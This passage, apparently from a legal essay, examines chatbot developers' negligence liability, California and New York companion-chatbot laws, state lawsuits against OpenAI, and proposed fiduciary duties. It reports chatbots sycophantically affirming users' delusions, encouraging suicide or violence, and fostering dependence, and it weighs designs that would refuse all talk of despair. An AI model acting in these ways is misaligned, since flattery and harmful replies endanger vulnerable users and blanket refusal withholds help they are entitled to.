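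The most demanding proposal is to pass dangerous conversations to a human reviewer. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 1.8 million people in the first row of the table, OpenAI would need 7,500 full-time reviewers. If its software also wrongly flagged 2 percent of everyone else, it would need about 100,000 more. Reviewers would also miss some people. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services. Staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. Under the Hand formula, human review of every flag is almost certainly too expensive, but review of the few hundred or few thousand most alarming conversations each day may well not be.

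### What safer designs take away

Each of these safeguards will sometimes go wrong, and much of the harm will fall on novelists, grieving people and users who value their privacy. The clinicians who graded OpenAI's replies agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so there is often no single right answer for a court to hold a developer to.

The people with most to lose may be those who have no other source of help. About 157 million Americans live in areas with too few mental-health professionals, according to Peart and colleagues. In England, 42 percent of people surveyed about community mental-health services said they had got worse while waiting for care. In a British survey of 2,000 adults, 37 percent had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of those, 66 percent found it beneficial, and 20 percent said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11 percent said a chatbot had given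 them harmful information about suicide, and 9 percent said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

A developer's lawyers would point out that twice as many people reported an averted crisis as reported a triggered one. These reports are people's own impressions, and nobody knows what would have happened to them without a chatbot. The comparison is also flawed because, under *Barker*, jurors weigh the benefits of the design that the plaintiff challenges, not of chatbots in general. If a less sycophantic model would have comforted nearly as many people, the comfort is not a reason to keep the sycophantic one.

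The survey is a better answer to a plaintiff who wants the chatbot to refuse all conversation about despair. That design would take the help away, and a jury should weigh that loss. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly for this reason. A developer that had to pay for every death, however careful it was, would get no credit for the crises its product averted and might protect itself by turning distressed people away.

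### Statutes and the attorneys general

Legislatures have started to set parts of the standard themselves. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator may not offer one without a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referral to crisis services. The operator must also make clear that the user is talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be children to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

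New York's law on AI companions came into force two months earlier. It requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, along with regular reminders that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and users have no right to sue under it. OpenAI could dispute that ChatGPT is a companion under either law, since people also use it to write code and plan holidays, but California's definition excludes systems that serve only purposes such as customer service, and ChatGPT is plainly not limited to those.

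Either statute could also matter in an ordinary negligence suit. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the plaintiff belongs to the group the statute was meant to protect. A suicidal user of a companion app with no crisis protocol closely fits these conditions, and his vulnerability puts him in the protected group. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

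The laws are a poor fit for many of the other plaintiffs. Peart and colleagues criticise both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which leaves out distress that emerges indirectly. The crisis protocol does not help a man whose chatbot agrees that he is a prophet unless he also expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Most of the conversations in the coordinated California cases also took place before the laws existed.

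A developer that obeys these statutes can still be liable for negligence, because courts usually treat a statute as a minimum. But they sometimes defer to the legislature. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin that carried an English warning, and the child suffered severe brain damage. The California Supreme Court refused to require a Spanish warning when the regulations called only for English. A developer could likewise argue that SB 243 strikes the right balance on referrals. That argument would be weak on sycophancy, which the statute does not address.

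AB 316 stops developers from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy, but it sets no standard of care. A developer may still argue that it could not have foreseen a particular failure or that the failure did not cause the harm.

State governments are also suing under older laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as being that OpenAI falsely assured the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. The states cite replies that encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent. They also accuse the company of using children's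 data without proper consent.

A user's medical history should matter much less in these cases, because a state that proves a company misled the public does not normally have to show that a particular person would have stayed well without the product. The suits could also affect private claims. If OpenAI did advertise ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", as the states allege, the advertising may have raised what an ordinary consumer expects. Companies may respond by promising less without making their products safer.

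### Proposals for a wider duty

Some scholars think the existing rules leave out too many injured users. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law usually gives no remedy for purely emotional or financial harm. He rejects a general duty not to cause distress, because a developer might then be liable for retiring a model that people loved. He instead proposes a duty to take care not to release a model whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did the same. His examples include fraud and a chatbot that sexually traumatises a child.

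He offers several grounds for it. Developers made the models whose behaviour is in question, and many have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who committed the fraud. The bank allegedly had reason to know that the employee was a risk.

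The proposal would protect vulnerable users less than it first appears to. A friend who keeps telling a manic man that he is a genius is foolish, but commits no crime and probably no tort. If a chatbot does the same and the man suffers weeks of terror without physical injury, a duty modelled on human wrongdoing might not cover him. It would cover him if the chatbot deliberately tormented him, but most plaintiffs do not allege that.

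Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a model's endorsement of a clearly psychotic user's delusions would be enough to send the question of breach to a jury. This would help more plaintiffs. The doctrine adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets jurors infer carelessness from an accident that does not usually happen without it. A bolder version would make the developer prove it was careful, partly because experts are scarce. Many of the people who understand these models well enough to testify have worked for the companies, own their shares or need their permission to study the models.

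He considers the objection that plaintiffs who can win without investigating what companies knew will stop exposing it. He answers that they will still want the internal documents, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. He adds that it would be unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation just because the public wants to know the results.

Scale raises a harder objection. If only one in a million of the 1.8 million people at risk received a terrible reply each week, there would still be about 94 such replies a year. A very careful developer could have that record, so one terrible reply is weaker evidence of carelessness than one exploding boiler. This is a good reason to prefer the milder version, under which jurors may infer negligence but do not have to. That version would also give the developer a strong incentive to test thoroughly and keep the results,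 which would be its best defence. Whenever the signs were spread over months, the parties could also dispute whether the user was clearly psychotic.

The philosopher Benjamin Lange would go further. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers can owe users the duties of a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, must put another person's interests first. He points to the developer's control over the system, the user's inability to check how it works, and the reliance that builds up over time. In his view, these become a fiduciary relationship because the developer designs the assistant to seem to act for the user, and so in effect undertakes to do so. The developer would then owe the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Even the developer of a general-purpose assistant could owe these duties to someone who used it for months and entrusted it with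 personal details.

The duty of loyalty would affect design most. A company that trains its model on measures of engagement or satisfaction may have a conflict of interest, because what keeps a lonely person talking may be bad for him. Lange thinks the developer would have to remove the conflict, neutralise it or stop. The duties would apply even if nobody was harmed, and a disclaimer in the terms of use would not cancel them. If a court accepted Lange's account, it might also find that the developer had the kind of special relationship with a suicidal user that Kenneth Nally's parents could not establish in their case.

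No court has to accept Lange's proposed duty, and there are serious objections to it. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier proposal to treat online companies as fiduciaries for their users' data, arguing that directors already owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A firm that earns money from attention cannot easily serve both shareholders and users. A doctor also knows her patient and can choose a treatment for him, while a developer chooses one design for many users whose interests conflict, such as a novelist who wants frankness and a man in crisis who needs caution. Lange leaves these conflicts for later work, but they are the central problem for vulnerable people. A narrower duty, covering only products sold as companions or sources of emotional support, would avoid much of this problem.

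### The incentive to know less

All of these duties may lead developers to avoid learning who is vulnerable. Plaintiffs can use what a company knows to prove that the harm was foreseeable, to support punitive damages and, if staff have read a threat, to strengthen the case for a duty to warn other people. OpenAI voluntarily published its estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and plaintiffs can now quote it. A cautious lawyer might advise other companies not to collect such figures.

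Ramakrishnan considers this a flaw in tort liability generally, but finds it especially worrying for AI because outsiders rely so heavily on developers to find out what their models do. He doubts that judges can fix it.

Existing rules limit what a developer gains by not knowing that its users are vulnerable. In negligence, a company is responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew, and a reasonable company with a billion users would look for signs of vulnerability. Under the risk-benefit test, jurors judge the product, so the developer gains little by having avoided that knowledge. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user whose messages to one model show that she is probably suicidal. A week later, a different model from the same company gives her dangerous information. He argues that the company should not escape liability just because the second model never saw the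 first conversation. The right question is whether the company could and should have connected the two conversations.

A plaintiff has to prove what the company would have found if it had looked for the harm, and the best evidence may never have existed. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages when a developer that has injured someone made no reasonable effort to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent investigators. These penalties would apply only to companies that lost in court, and a company that never looked is less likely to lose. He concludes that liability has to work alongside regulation that checks products before anyone is hurt.

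The law could also keep developers' safety research out of most lawsuits. California does this for the records of hospital peer-review committees, so that doctors can examine one another's mistakes candidly. A similar privilege might encourage developers to study their most vulnerable users, but it would also hide the kind of internal discussion that persuaded the jurors in the *K.G.M.* trial. It would therefore be hard to justify unless developers had to publish their findings.

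From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A company whose software misses most people in distress will report a reassuringly low number, so the figure will mean little without independent tests. Tests like the one by Peart and colleagues require only access to the product, and a plaintiff can use them to show what the developer would have learned by running them first.
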